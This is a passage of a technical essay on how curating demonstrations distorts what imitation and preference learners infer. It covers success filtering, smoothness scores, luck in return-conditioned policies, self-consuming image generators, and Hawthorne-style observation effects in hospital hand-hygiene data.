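One of the CUPID experiments shows that such a filter can select against a whole strategy. A real arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations the operator slid the bin into place, and in the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. Before the test, the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable but didn't alter the bin's appearance. The policy trained on all the clips always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID filtered out sliding clips, a policy trained on the remaining clips picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

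That is the right selection for a robot that has to move this bin. But the sliding clips weren't mistakes, and all of them had succeeded with the original bin. Under the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, two sliding clips for every pick-and-place clip put sliding ln 2, or 0.69, ahead. If a filter left one sliding clip for every four of the others, sliding would come out 1.39 behind. (The researchers chose the two-to-one ratio, so even the 0.69 isn't a natural preference.)

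Filters that scored motion quality did the opposite. Two of them gave the pick-and-place clips lower scores because those clips varied more, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin and failing. Both filters treated uniformity as quality, although nobody had asked the operators about this.

Lee and colleagues' filter uses a more visible standard, favouring demonstrations that help a policy predict the actions in a small reference set, such as ten successful clips of someone moving a can. Whoever picks the clips decides what counts as good. Lee and colleagues also found that selecting single moments instead of whole trajectories kept too many grasps and removed some of the different strategies that had worked.

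It isn't clear how well CUPID works on other people's tasks. Sojib and colleagues compared several filters on two tasks from each of two datasets, dropping half the demonstrations each time. They ran each comparison once with numerical state data as the policy's input and once with images. Across these runs, policies trained on CUPID's selection averaged 53% success, against 58% with no filtering and 74% with the group's own smoothness score. Each group reports good results for its own method, as is common in this literature. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TUCO* that CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it can select many that teach the same thing and miss one that would complement them. Their alternative also favors demonstrations that affect the robot's attempts in ways that those already chosen do not. When they used it to pick simulated demonstrations for training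 real robots, success on three tasks was 35 to 80 percentage points higher than with the full pool.

### Smoothness and careful people

Smoothness scores are attractive because they need no trained policy and no robot. Sojib and colleagues report that ranking a dataset took about ten seconds with their smoothness score and six hours with CUPID. The idea of scoring smoothness comes from research on human movement, where skilled reaching tends to be smooth.

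Kulkarni and colleagues use two scores. To compute spectral arc length, they split the arm's speed over time into frequencies, plot the logarithm of each frequency's strength and measure the length of the resulting curve. A shorter curve indicates smoother motion. To compute trajectory-envelope distance, they fit a smooth path to the recorded one, handling the moments around contact separately, and measure how far apart the two paths are.

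People also move unevenly when they are being careful. Someone carrying a full cup may stop to check that it is level, and someone opening a microwave may pause to check that nothing is blocking the door. Kulkarni and colleagues list hesitation, along with tremor, as a form of noisy execution. Sojib and colleagues count prolonged pauses and repeated trial and error among the marks of a non-expert. These scores therefore seem likely to penalise checking, but this is an inference, since neither study separates careful pauses from confused ones. The size of the penalty may also differ between scores. Trajectory-envelope distance compares paths after aligning them in time, so it should penalise standing still only slightly, though it would penalise moving the wrist for a second look more.

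The score used in the microwave study may penalise pauses more directly than its description suggests. It takes the position of the robot's hand over time, splits it into frequencies and adds up the power in all of them, with a higher total counting as worse. But by a standard identity, Parseval's theorem, that total equals the sum of the squared positions over time, up to a scaling factor:

Σ |X(Ω)|² = T · Σ |x(t)|²

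where x(t) is the position at step t, T is the number of steps and X(Ω) is the strength of frequency Ω. High frequencies get no extra weight. Unless the software corrects for length, an operator who holds the arm still and looks at the door makes the score worse with every second. This could even be part of why the score works, because beginners' clips tend to run long.

Suppose one of the older adults is indifferent between checking the door before opening it and just opening it, and does each in 10 of 20 clips. A 40% cut removes eight clips, and all eight contain a check. That leaves 10 clips without a check and two with one. A learner that doesn't know about the filter will infer that the person values skipping the check more than checking, by ln 5, or about 1.6. This error would be worrying in a robot meant for that person's kitchen.

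How people control the arm also affects smoothness. Kulkarni and colleagues scored five tasks recorded in three ways and found that people who moved the arm by hand produced the smoothest clips, followed by those using virtual-reality controllers and then those using a 3D mouse. Policies trained on the smoother kinds of clips also performed better. But a smoothness filter applied to a mixed pool would remove mostly 3D-mouse clips, along with whatever was distinctive about the people who used that device.

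### Finding defects and training better policies

A natural way to judge a filter is to plant defective clips and see whether it detects them. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) tested whether the filters that detect defects best also produce the best policies.

The task was to pick up a simulated bowl and carry it to a plate. A script produced 80 demonstrations, and in 64 of them the gripper opened during the lift and dropped the bowl. A policy trained on all 80 succeeded in 3.3% of trials, while one trained on only the 16 clean demonstrations succeeded in 93.3%. Bedi then ranked the demonstrations with each of seven metrics and, for each metric, trained a policy on the top 60, using three random seeds and 30 trials per seed.

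Detection was measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the metric ranks a randomly chosen clean clip above a randomly chosen defective one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. With 16 clean and 64 defective clips there are 1,024 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.804 means the metric ranks about 823 of them correctly.

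| Metric | What it favours | AUROC | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | Gripper stays closed for longer | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Ensemble | Half smoothness, half gripper timing | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to individual clean clips | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | Similarity to the average clean clip | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | Smooth changes in action | 0.447 | 63.3% |
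| Isolation forest | Actions that aren't outliers | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Entropy | Little variation in the actions | 0.280 | 77.8% |

Gripper timing, the best detector by AUROC, produced one of the worst policies. Bedi's explanation is that it ranked the defective clips by how late the arm dropped the bowl, so filtering on it kept the clips with late drops and removed some clean ones. AUROC also depends on the whole ranking, whereas a filter applies a single cutoff.

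Clip length also confounded the results. Defective clips ran to the 500-step limit, while clean ones ended after about 325 steps. Before Bedi cut all the clips to the same length, five of the metrics had a perfect AUROC, including one that only measured path length. After the cut, the AUROC for path length fell to 0.5, which is no better than chance.

I would be cautious about the exact numbers, for several reasons.

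Keeping 60 clips when only 16 are clean leaves at least 44 defective ones, whichever metric ranks them. The policies that reached 90% success therefore learned from sets that were at least 73% defective, while the one that reached 3.3% learned from a set that was 80% defective. Which defective clips remain could matter, but the gap in success is very large for such a small difference in the share of defective clips. The text also calls gripper timing the worst filter, although isolation forest did worse, and describes an AUROC of 0.440 as above chance, which is 0.5. It gives the rank correlation between detection and success as −0.14, whereas the table's figures give about +0.07. Both values are close to zero, so this discrepancy doesn't change the main conclusion.

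The experiment covers one simulated task, one kind of defect and three seeds, and results for some metrics varied widely between seeds. Three of the metrics also used clean reference clips. Someone who has clean clips can train on them directly, and in this testbed 47 were enough for 90% success. Still, the experiment is a good reason to judge a filter by the policy trained on the clips it keeps. A script made all the clips, so the experiment doesn't test whether a filter preserves anyone's preferences.

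### Keeping the failures

Some researchers keep failed attempts and try to learn from them, but simply adding them to the training set does little good. In *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026) recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts to lift a simulated cube, and labelled each one. A standard policy succeeded in 71.0% of trials when trained on the successes alone and 71.6% when trained on both.

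The paper's own method gives each clip a small set of adjustable numbers that shift the network's attention, or how much weight it puts on different parts of its input. Training pushes the attention patterns for successes and failures apart. When the robot starts a new attempt, the software finds the successful clip with the most similar opening image and uses that clip's numbers. This method reached 74.2% with successes alone and 77.8% with the failures included. Choosing which failures to keep is also a form of curation. Adding only the ten most similar to successes gave 79.4%, while adding the ten least similar gave 71.8%. Near misses seem to be more useful than failures that looked little like successes, although the results varied by several points between training runs.

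Park and colleagues' system, VINE, has a planner that learns from both successes and failures and a controller that learns movements only from successes. They label a clip a success if it reaches the target, and a failure if it violates the instruction or ends in a state the robot can't recover from. The planner proposes sequences of steps, such as moving an obstacle and then putting an object in a drawer. It predicts the scene after each step and estimates the probability of reaching the goal before an irrecoverable state. The controller then carries out the most promising plan.

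When its training data included failures, VINE succeeded in 61% of plug-insertion trials and 75% of drawer-packing trials, compared with 50% and 66% for a version that searched through plans without learning from failures. The gains were larger in arrangements that the training data didn't contain. The way failures are used in training matters. When the researchers trained a standard model on all the clips, labeled as successes or failures, its plug-insertion success rate fell from 48% to 30%. On another simulated benchmark, VINE beat a fine-tuned standard model by less than two points on average.

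Keeping failed demonstrations preserves evidence of what people tried and, with suitable methods, can help infer rewards. But VINE's planner learns which plans work, and people often want something that is unlikely to work. For example, an operator who keeps trying to put a plug in an awkward socket may need to keep the easier one free.

### Success rates and operators' wishes

All of these studies measure success by a criterion the researchers chose. In Miyamoto and colleagues' task, an attempt succeeds once the centre of the cube is more than 4 cm above the table, so a gentle lift and a violent one count the same. A filter that raises the success rate may therefore remove gentle lifts, keep them or favour them, and the success rate wouldn't show which.

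Kulkarni and colleagues came closest to consulting the operators. They compared smoothness with operators' own ratings of each attempt's difficulty, and the attempts rated easier were smoother. This supports smoothness as a sign of fluent control, but an operator can find a way of doing a task difficult and still want the robot to use it.

A direct test would need an independent record of what operators want. Researchers could show each operator pairs of videos, such as a quick lift and a slower one that includes a check, and ask which the robot should copy. They could fit one reward function to all of that operator's clips and another to only the clips that passed the filter, and count how often each predicts the operator's choices.

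## Keeping only the winners when chance decides outcomes

A success filter can label every attempt correctly and still mislead a learner, because some successes are lucky. By Bayes' rule, the share of an action among the successes is

P(action | success) = P(action) · P(success | action) / P(success)

Keeping only successful demonstrations increases the share of actions that succeed more often than average. If only outstanding results count as success, this can favor an action that is the most likely to produce one but has bad results on average.

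### A hundred demonstrators and a gamble

Suppose 100 people each play a game once. Fifty take a sure 5 points. The other 50 gamble, winning 10 points with probability 0.3 and otherwise losing 10, for an average of −4 points. With typical luck, 15 gamblers win and 35 lose.

A curator who wants only the best players keeps the top 15 scores. All 15 players gambled, and each recording shows a gain of 10 points. A less demanding curator keeps every score of at least 5, which leaves 65 people, 15 of whom gambled.

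A cloned policy that reproduces the proportions in its data averages 0.5 points when it learns from all 100 people. When it learns from the 65, it gambles 23% of the time and averages 2.9 points. When it learns from only the top 15, it always gambles and averages −4, so the strict curator would have done better by keeping all 100.

The result of IRL depends on whether the learner knows the true odds or estimates them from the recordings it receives. We illustrate this with the noisy-choice model with λ = 1 and a learner that scores each option as w times its expected points.

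| Recordings kept | Gamblers | Clone's average score | w, true odds | w, odds from the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores of at least 5 | 15 of 65 | 2.9 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Top 15 | 15 of 15 | −4 | falls without limit | rises without limit |

The full set gives w = 0 because people split evenly between the options and expected points don't predict their choices. In the 65 recordings, the gamble appears to give 10 points every time, yet more than three quarters of the players chose 5 instead. A learner that takes those recordings at face value infers that people dislike points.

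When only the top 15 are kept, a learner that knows the odds also infers that people dislike points, because everyone it sees gives up 9 points on average to gamble. If it instead estimates the odds from the recordings and knows from another source that a sure 5 points was available, it infers that people love points and that gambling is how to get them. A robot that acted on this inference would lose 4 points per game.

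Keeping only the winners causes two errors. The first is a shift in the proportions of the group of 65, because a gambler's recording survives with probability 0.3 and everyone else's with probability 1. The retention formula covers this shift. The wrong odds are a separate error, caused by chance deciding which gamblers' recordings survived.

### Studying the firms that survived

Management researchers encountered this problem long before robot researchers did. Denrell (2003) pointed out in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that the firms we can observe have survived a process that eliminated many others, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful. As a result, risky practices can look good even if they have no relation to performance among all the firms that tried them.

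In an invented example, a hundred cautious firms each earn 10 a year. Of a hundred bold firms, half earn 30 and half lose 10 and close, so the bold firms also average 10. Among the 150 survivors, the bold firms earn three times as much as the cautious ones. Someone who compares the survivors' practices with their profits will recommend boldness, but someone who only counts how many survivors follow each practice will find that most are cautious. The group of 65 players has the same pattern, because it includes few gamblers and all of them won.

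Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell came to the idea. A seminar speaker said that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and could win over sceptics. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly took the same qualities, since a stubborn and persuasive founder loses far more money on a bad project. He objects on similar grounds to the advice to focus on a single core product. Many successful companies do so, but so did Kodak and Xerox.

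Denrell told Krakovsky that statistical techniques could correct for missing failures if those were the only problem. But people also describe the same conduct differently once they know the result, calling a decision visionary if it succeeded and reckless if it failed. An annotator who grades a recording after seeing how it ends could easily do the same.

Experiments suggest that people copy lucky winners, but only modestly. Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019), in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, asked 96 people to choose six times between a sure $1.10 and an even chance of $2 or nothing. Each participant first saw the choices and earnings of a supposed earlier player. The most and least successful of these players had both gambled five times, but the most successful had earned $11.10 and the least successful $1.10. Participants who saw the most successful player gambled 2.56 times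 on average, compared with 1.33 times for those who saw the least successful.

The difference cost each person only about 12 cents, because each gamble is worth 10 cents less than the sure option. (The paper gives 74 cents, which doesn't fit the odds it describes.) In a second experiment, participants could choose which player to look at. A third picked the winner and only 11% picked the loser, but 56% picked someone with an average result.

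Strict selection can also backfire when nobody is gambling. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens model performance as skill plus noise, with skill unrelated to risk-taking. In their model, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall.

### Policies that aim for a high score

Some learning systems apply a success filter without discarding any data. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward the recorded trajectory went on to collect. An engineer then enters a high target return, and the system takes the actions that usually came before returns of that size, so in effect it copies only the trajectories that scored well.

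Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this can fail however much data the system has. In their simplest test, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average. The recorded player chose among the three at random. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so it accounts for a third of all the trajectories that end with a return of 1. A policy with a target of 1 therefore takes that gamble a third of the time, and its average return is

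(1/3)(−2.5) + (2/3)(1) ≈ −0.17

They also proved when a target is safe. With unlimited data, such a policy reliably achieves a target exactly when knowing that the target was reached doesn't change the odds of what happens after each action:

P(next situation | history, action) = P(next situation | history, action, target reached)

The 100-player game violates this condition. A gamble wins with probability 0.3, but among gambles that ended with 10 points it won every time.

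Their remedy is to aim for something that depends only on the player's own actions. The method, called ESPER, has three stages:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Training rewards it for clusters that help to predict the player's actions and penalises it for clusters that help a second network predict what happens next. This removes information about luck.
2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
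3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the cluster's average return. The engineer then chooses a target from among those averages.

In the 100-player game, ESPER should group the gamblers into one cluster, averaging −4, and the other players into another, averaging 5. A target of 5 then produces the safe choice. But if a curator has already removed the 35 losers, the gamblers' cluster averages 10 and ESPER recommends gambling.

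Paster and colleagues also tested the method on two games. One was Connect Four against an opponent that fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. The other was a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which making a 128 tile earned a reward of 1. They compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The highest possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

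| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, the method never averaged more than 0.2. In the game 2048, training it on all five million steps instead of 5% of them didn't help. Conservative Q-learning solved the gambling task as well as ESPER did, so clustering isn't the only remedy, but both methods need data that includes the failures. ESPER also needs a good model of how the environment behaves, and its results can vary with the training settings and the clusters it happens to find.

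### A defence of imitating success

Success filtering may be better than these failures suggest. In the gambling task, −0.17 is still better than choosing at random, which averages less than −0.5. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proved that exact imitation of successful trajectories never lowers the success rate. The guarantee requires "success" to be what one wants to maximise, and passing a high score threshold often isn't.

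When scores vary, a curator can meet this requirement by keeping recordings in proportion to their scores. In the 100-player game, the curator would rescale the scores so that −10 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, then keep each recording with a probability equal to its rescaled score. This keeps the recordings of all 15 winning gamblers, none of the losing gamblers, and on average 37.5 of the 50 cautious players. A clone trained on these recordings gambles 29% of the time and averages 2.4 points.

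That is much better than the original 0.5 but worse than the 2.9 from keeping every score of at least 5. Russo explains that thresholds can have this advantage because the gain from imitating success depends on how much the success rate differs between actions, and a threshold can widen that difference. In a simulation with one reliably good option and 99 volatile, mediocre ones, raising the threshold helped at first. Past a certain point, higher thresholds began to select volatile options for their occasional very high scores, and the policy became worse than the original.

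Proportional filtering is safe but can be very slow. In Russo's example, two options succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If people choose each one half the time, one round of filtering raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

The improved policy can make new attempts, which are then filtered in the same way. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly mild conditions, repeating this process leads to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes took. With Russo's two options, it takes about 230 rounds for the policy to choose the better one 99% of the time.

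In the 100-player game, each round of proportional filtering multiplies the odds of gambling by 0.3/0.75, or 0.4. After five rounds, only 1% of attempts are gambles, which is very good for the score. But a learner that treats those attempts as evidence of what people like will rate the safe option 4.6 higher than the gamble, although the original players split evenly between the two.

### MimicGen's success filter

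Robot researchers already filter for success when they expand a small set of human demonstrations into a large dataset. *MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) produced more than 50,000 demonstrations from about 200 recorded by people. The software cuts a human demonstration into segments, each involving one object, such as grasping a mug. It shifts each segment to match the object's position in a new scene, joins the segments and has the robot carry out the resulting motion. The software keeps the attempt only if the robot completes the task.

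This is very useful for teaching skills. For most tasks, the software started from ten human demonstrations and generated new ones until it had 1,000 successes. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, policies trained on ten human demonstrations succeeded 11.3% of the time, and those trained on 1,000 generated ones 90.7%.

The filter can also make a few people's movements, or a few movements by one person, dominate the data. In one version of a gear-assembly task, only 8.2% of attempts succeeded, so the software needed about 12,000 attempts to collect 1,000 successes. It tried the ten human demonstrations about equally often, but more than 850 of the successes came from three of them. Those three averaged at least 283 successes each, and the other seven averaged at most 21. Under the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, a learner would infer that the operator valued each of the three movements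 about 2.6 more than each of the others.

The operator had recorded each of the ten once, so the difference came from how well the movements transferred to new scenes. Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that some movements may be easier for the robot's controller to follow. The random placement of the objects also matters, since a good movement may fail when an object is in an awkward position.

The filter selects scenes as well as movements. The researchers divided the possible object positions in a task into coarse bins. Successful attempts covered only 43.5% of the bins for one assembly task, compared with 98.8% for one version of a coffee-making task. The filter checked only whether the robot completed the task, so it could also keep attempts in which the robot had knocked into something.

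### Retraining on the outputs that users choose

Users' choices can repeatedly filter the images used to train image generators. Midjourney, for example, offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains images that users chose this way. If a company trains its next model on such images and users then choose among that model's outputs, the selection compounds.

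Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this process leads. Let p_t(x) be the probability that the model produces output x after t rounds of retraining, and let r(x) be how much users like it. Each round has three steps:

1. The model produces K independent outputs, x₁ to x_K.
2. A user picks output x_k with probability exp(r(x_k)) / Σ exp(r(x_j)), which is the noisy-choice rule with λ = 1.
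3. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of the chosen outputs.

When K is very large, the update takes a simple form:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

where E[exp(r)] is the average of exp(r) over the current model's outputs. After t rounds, p_t(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)). This is also the solution that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) aims for when it trains a model towards answers people prefer while penalising it for moving away from the original model. Here the penalty has a weight of 1/t, so it weakens with every round. Nobody has to build a reward function, because the users' choices have the same effect.

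With smaller K the change is slower but leads to the same place. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. Users' satisfaction therefore keeps rising until all outputs have practically the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs that users like best. Outputs that tie for first place keep their original proportions, so some variety can survive, but everything else disappears.

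The theorem assumes that all users share one reward function and choose by the noisy-choice rule, that the reward has an upper limit, and that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly. The final convergence result also requires the first model to produce top-rated outputs with positive probability. Real users disagree and real models make errors, so the theorem predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

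Suppose the first model produces two styles equally often, and users like the first slightly more, by 0.5. When K, the number of images per request, is large, the odds in favour of the first style grow by a factor of 1.65 per round. After ten rounds it makes up 99.3% of the output. Someone who took those images as a record of what people choose to make would infer a preference of 5, ten times the real one. With only four images per request, the first round raises the first style's share to 59%, compared with 62% for large K.

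To test the theory, the researchers retrained an image generator ten times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round it generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, using a classifier in place of users to choose them. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the class proportions still became increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

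Mixing in real data can limit the drift. When the researchers used one chosen image for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off. They also prove that the drift is limited if the ratio of chosen to original data is below 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of images per request. With four images per request, the proof applies only if chosen images make up less than a quarter of the training data, which may be hard to ensure for images collected from the web.

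Only the preferences of the people who do the choosing count. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation for one dataset of image ratings that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies. Later work relaxes the assumption that all users are sincere and alike. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers curators who choose images to mislead the model, and finds on CIFAR-10 that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't prevent the damage. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) considers users with differing preferences.

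### When success filtering is harmless

If the same actions always lead to the same result, luck can't mislead the learner. A policy that copies a successful trajectory from the same starting point will succeed too. Paster and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed for so long because researchers had mostly tested return-conditioned policies on simulated walking robots and Atari games, where chance plays little part. In Russo's analysis, text generation also works this way, because choosing the next word always adds exactly that word.

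Whether chance decides an outcome also depends on what the learner can observe. The correct answer to a multiple-choice question is fixed, but a student who doesn't know it can still guess correctly. A filter that keeps correct answers will keep some of these guesses, along with whatever bad reasoning came before them.

Inferred preferences can still be distorted when outcomes are predictable, though, because the filter removes every recording of an action that always fails. The filter leaves preferences unchanged only if the options in each situation have equal success rates. Suppose a commuter drives to work by either of two roads, each of which is blocked on 30% of days. Discarding the late journeys removes the same fraction from both, so the inferred preference between the roads is still right. But both roads look perfectly reliable, which will mislead anyone who uses the recordings to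 plan a journey. If the commuter also sometimes takes a slower train that is never late, the filter keeps all the train journeys and only 70% of the drives. With λ = 1, the train's inferred value relative to either road is 0.36 too high.

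## The Hawthorne studies and behaviour under observation

Even a dataset that keeps every clip can mislead a learner if people behaved differently on camera. The 0.5 that the camera added to careful washing in the dishwashing example was illustrative, but researchers have spent about a century trying to measure such changes in real people. They usually call these changes the Hawthorne effect, after a factory where studies produced much weaker evidence than their reputation suggests.

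### The lighting experiments

In 1924 Western Electric and the National Research Council began testing whether better lighting would raise output at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. Engineers varied the artificial light in three departments, where women assembled relays (switches for telephone exchanges) and wound coils of wire, and recorded how much the women produced. After the first winter they experimented on only one of the three groups. In the last phase, which ended in 1927, that group worked in a room with blacked-out windows. The factory's original lamps had given 4 foot-candles of light. The engineers lowered the light in the room in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4 and kept it there for one day.

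More experiments, from 1928 to 1932, varied conditions such as rest breaks and the length of the working day. Academic consultants, most prominently Elton Mayo, worked on them.

Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, concluded that the familiar descriptions of the Hawthorne lighting data are "entirely fictional". In the textbook version, output rose after every change in the lighting, even when the experimenters brought back the poor light. This is usually taken to show that the women worked harder because researchers were paying attention to them. Nobody had properly analysed the data, which experts thought had been destroyed, until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston.

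The engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, so each new level began on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays compared with the days before, but Levitt and List found that it jumped just as much on Mondays when the lights stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low. After they controlled for weather, holidays and other influences, lighting changes had no significant immediate effect overall. When they separated increases in light from decreases, the only significant response was a fall in output on days when the light went up.

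The longer trends are more ambiguous. In the first year, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level and then slipped when the experiments paused for the summer, which looks like a Hawthorne effect. In the second year, output in the experimental room peaked at around 20% above the starting level. But it also rose substantially in the other two rooms, where the experiments had ended, and all three declined again in summer. Someone with data from only the experimental room would have credited the experiment with gains that other workers made without it. (The engineers were still recording output in the other rooms, so this comparison tests the effect of experimenting on people more than the effect of measuring them.)

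Levitt and List did find some hints of an effect. Output was 3% to 4% higher during the experiments than before them, although this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Output also rose with artificial light but not with daylight, as one would expect if workers were responding to what the experimenters controlled, but a typical change in artificial light moved output by less than 1%.

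According to Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, the researchers who ran the later experiments studied a small number of volunteers and removed some workers for gross insubordination. Removing uncooperative workers can raise a group's average output even if observation changes nobody's behaviour, so selection may explain some of the famous result.

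### Why reviewers doubt that there is one effect

Observation may still affect behaviour, even though the original evidence is weak. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covered 19 studies designed to measure such an effect, 18 of them in the health sciences. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of an effect.

Reviews usually report these effects as odds ratios. In the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, the logarithm of the odds ratio is g, the motive that observation adds:

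g = ln( odds when observed / odds when unobserved )

The pooled odds ratio in the review was 1.17, so g is about 0.16. That would raise a behaviour from 50% to 54%. But the average covers very different results, as four of the studies show:

| People | Kind of observation | Behaviour | Without | With | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish voters | Interview before the election | Voting | 93% | 95% | 0.36 |
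| Paediatricians | Audio recording and questionnaires | Withholding antibiotics in viral cases | 54% | 83% | 1.43 |
| Intensive-care staff | Announced observer instead of a covert one | Using hand rub when required | 29% | 45% | 0.69 |
| Obstetricians | Knowing that a study was checking accuracy | Estimating a baby's weight to within 10% | 67.9% | 68.5% | 0.03 |

A small change in behaviour can reflect a strong motive. Turnout among the voters rose by only two percentage points, but 93% of them would have voted anyway, and raising turnout from that level takes a fairly large push. The obstetricians hardly changed, presumably because trying harder doesn't make anyone much better at guessing a baby's weight. Filming people should affect their behaviour most where they can easily choose to act differently.

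McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect. The studies they reviewed used the name for the effects of answering a questionnaire, being watched, and knowing about a study. Chance could not explain most of the variation between the studies' results, and hardly any tested why people had changed their behaviour. The reviewers proposed the broader term "research participation effects" as a starting point for studying the causes.

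Newer evidence gives more reason to be careful with averages. Berkhout and colleagues became interested in the effect after a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Vaccination rose by about 3% both in the group that saw the advertising and in the group that didn't, while it fell in the surrounding district. Across 15 studies, they found a pooled odds ratio of 1.41, or a g of 0.34. The odds ratio was only 1.04 in the eight better-quality studies, compared with 1.79 in the seven weaker ones.

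Their definition of the effect also includes differences between people who agree to join a study and those who refuse. For a system that learns from demonstrations, it's better to separate these differences from the effect of being watched, because an unusually conscientious volunteer behaves the same way at home, while behaviour put on for the camera stops when the camera is gone.

### Clean hands in hospitals

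Hospital staff know when they are supposed to clean their hands, and many hospitals send auditors to the wards to check that they do. Electronic dispensers can count hand cleaning when no auditor is there, so hand cleaning is one of the best cases for comparing observed and unobserved behaviour.

For *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used an electronic system that recorded every use of soap and hand rub in two hospital units for eight months. The system also tracked where the auditors were.

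| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| One to five minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| Same dispensers in the previous week | 1.07 |

The rate just before the auditors arrived makes it unlikely that they just happened to come when the hallways were busy. The extra cleaning took place in the hallways, where an auditor could see it, and there was no significant change inside patients' rooms.

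*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues) found that staff on two transplant wards cleaned their hands about 2.5 times as often in the room nearest the auditor. The increase was smaller further away and didn't last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies, including this one, and reported effects from 4.2% to 65.3%, with a median of 35.6%. The reviewers thought the methods were generally poor. They listed the effect in the transplant-ward study as only 16.4%, so the size evidently depends heavily on which rooms and hours are compared.

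*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) combined dispenser counts with direct observation, because the counts alone don't show how often staff should have cleaned their hands. The study took place in a German intensive care unit that had promoted hand hygiene for years. A trained student openly watched two rooms on ten weekday mornings and saw staff disinfect their hands on 70% of the occasions that required it. Dispensers in those rooms recorded 3.9 uses per patient per hour while the student was watching and 2.6 on mornings when nobody was.

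The researchers put the reduction at 24% and concluded that staff followed the rules about 53% of the time when unobserved. The two counts imply a reduction of a third, which would put unobserved compliance at about 47%. The rate dropped back to its usual level immediately after each session. The student's presence affected whether people cleaned their hands much more than how much disinfectant they used each time, which hardly changed.

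### What a learner would infer from observed shifts

Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system to learn how staff weigh clean hands against speed, using only shifts with an observer present. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports suitable figures from two rooms in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. According to an electronic system, staff cleaned their hands on 70.6% of the required occasions when a human observer was present and 40.3% when there was none. Under the noisy-choice model with λ = 1, the inferred value of cleaning one's hands compared with moving on is

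ln(0.706 / 0.294) ≈ 0.88 with an observer

ln(0.403 / 0.597) ≈ −0.39 without one

The learner infers from the observed shifts that staff prefer to clean their hands, although on unobserved shifts they more often skip it. The German figures give a smaller error:

| Unit | Observed | Unobserved | Value inferred from observed shifts | Value inferred from unobserved shifts | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
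| São Paulo | 70.6% | 40.3% | 0.88 | −0.39 | 1.27 |
| Germany, published estimate | 70% | 53% | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Germany, from the dispenser counts | 70% | 47% | 0.85 | −0.12 | 0.97 |

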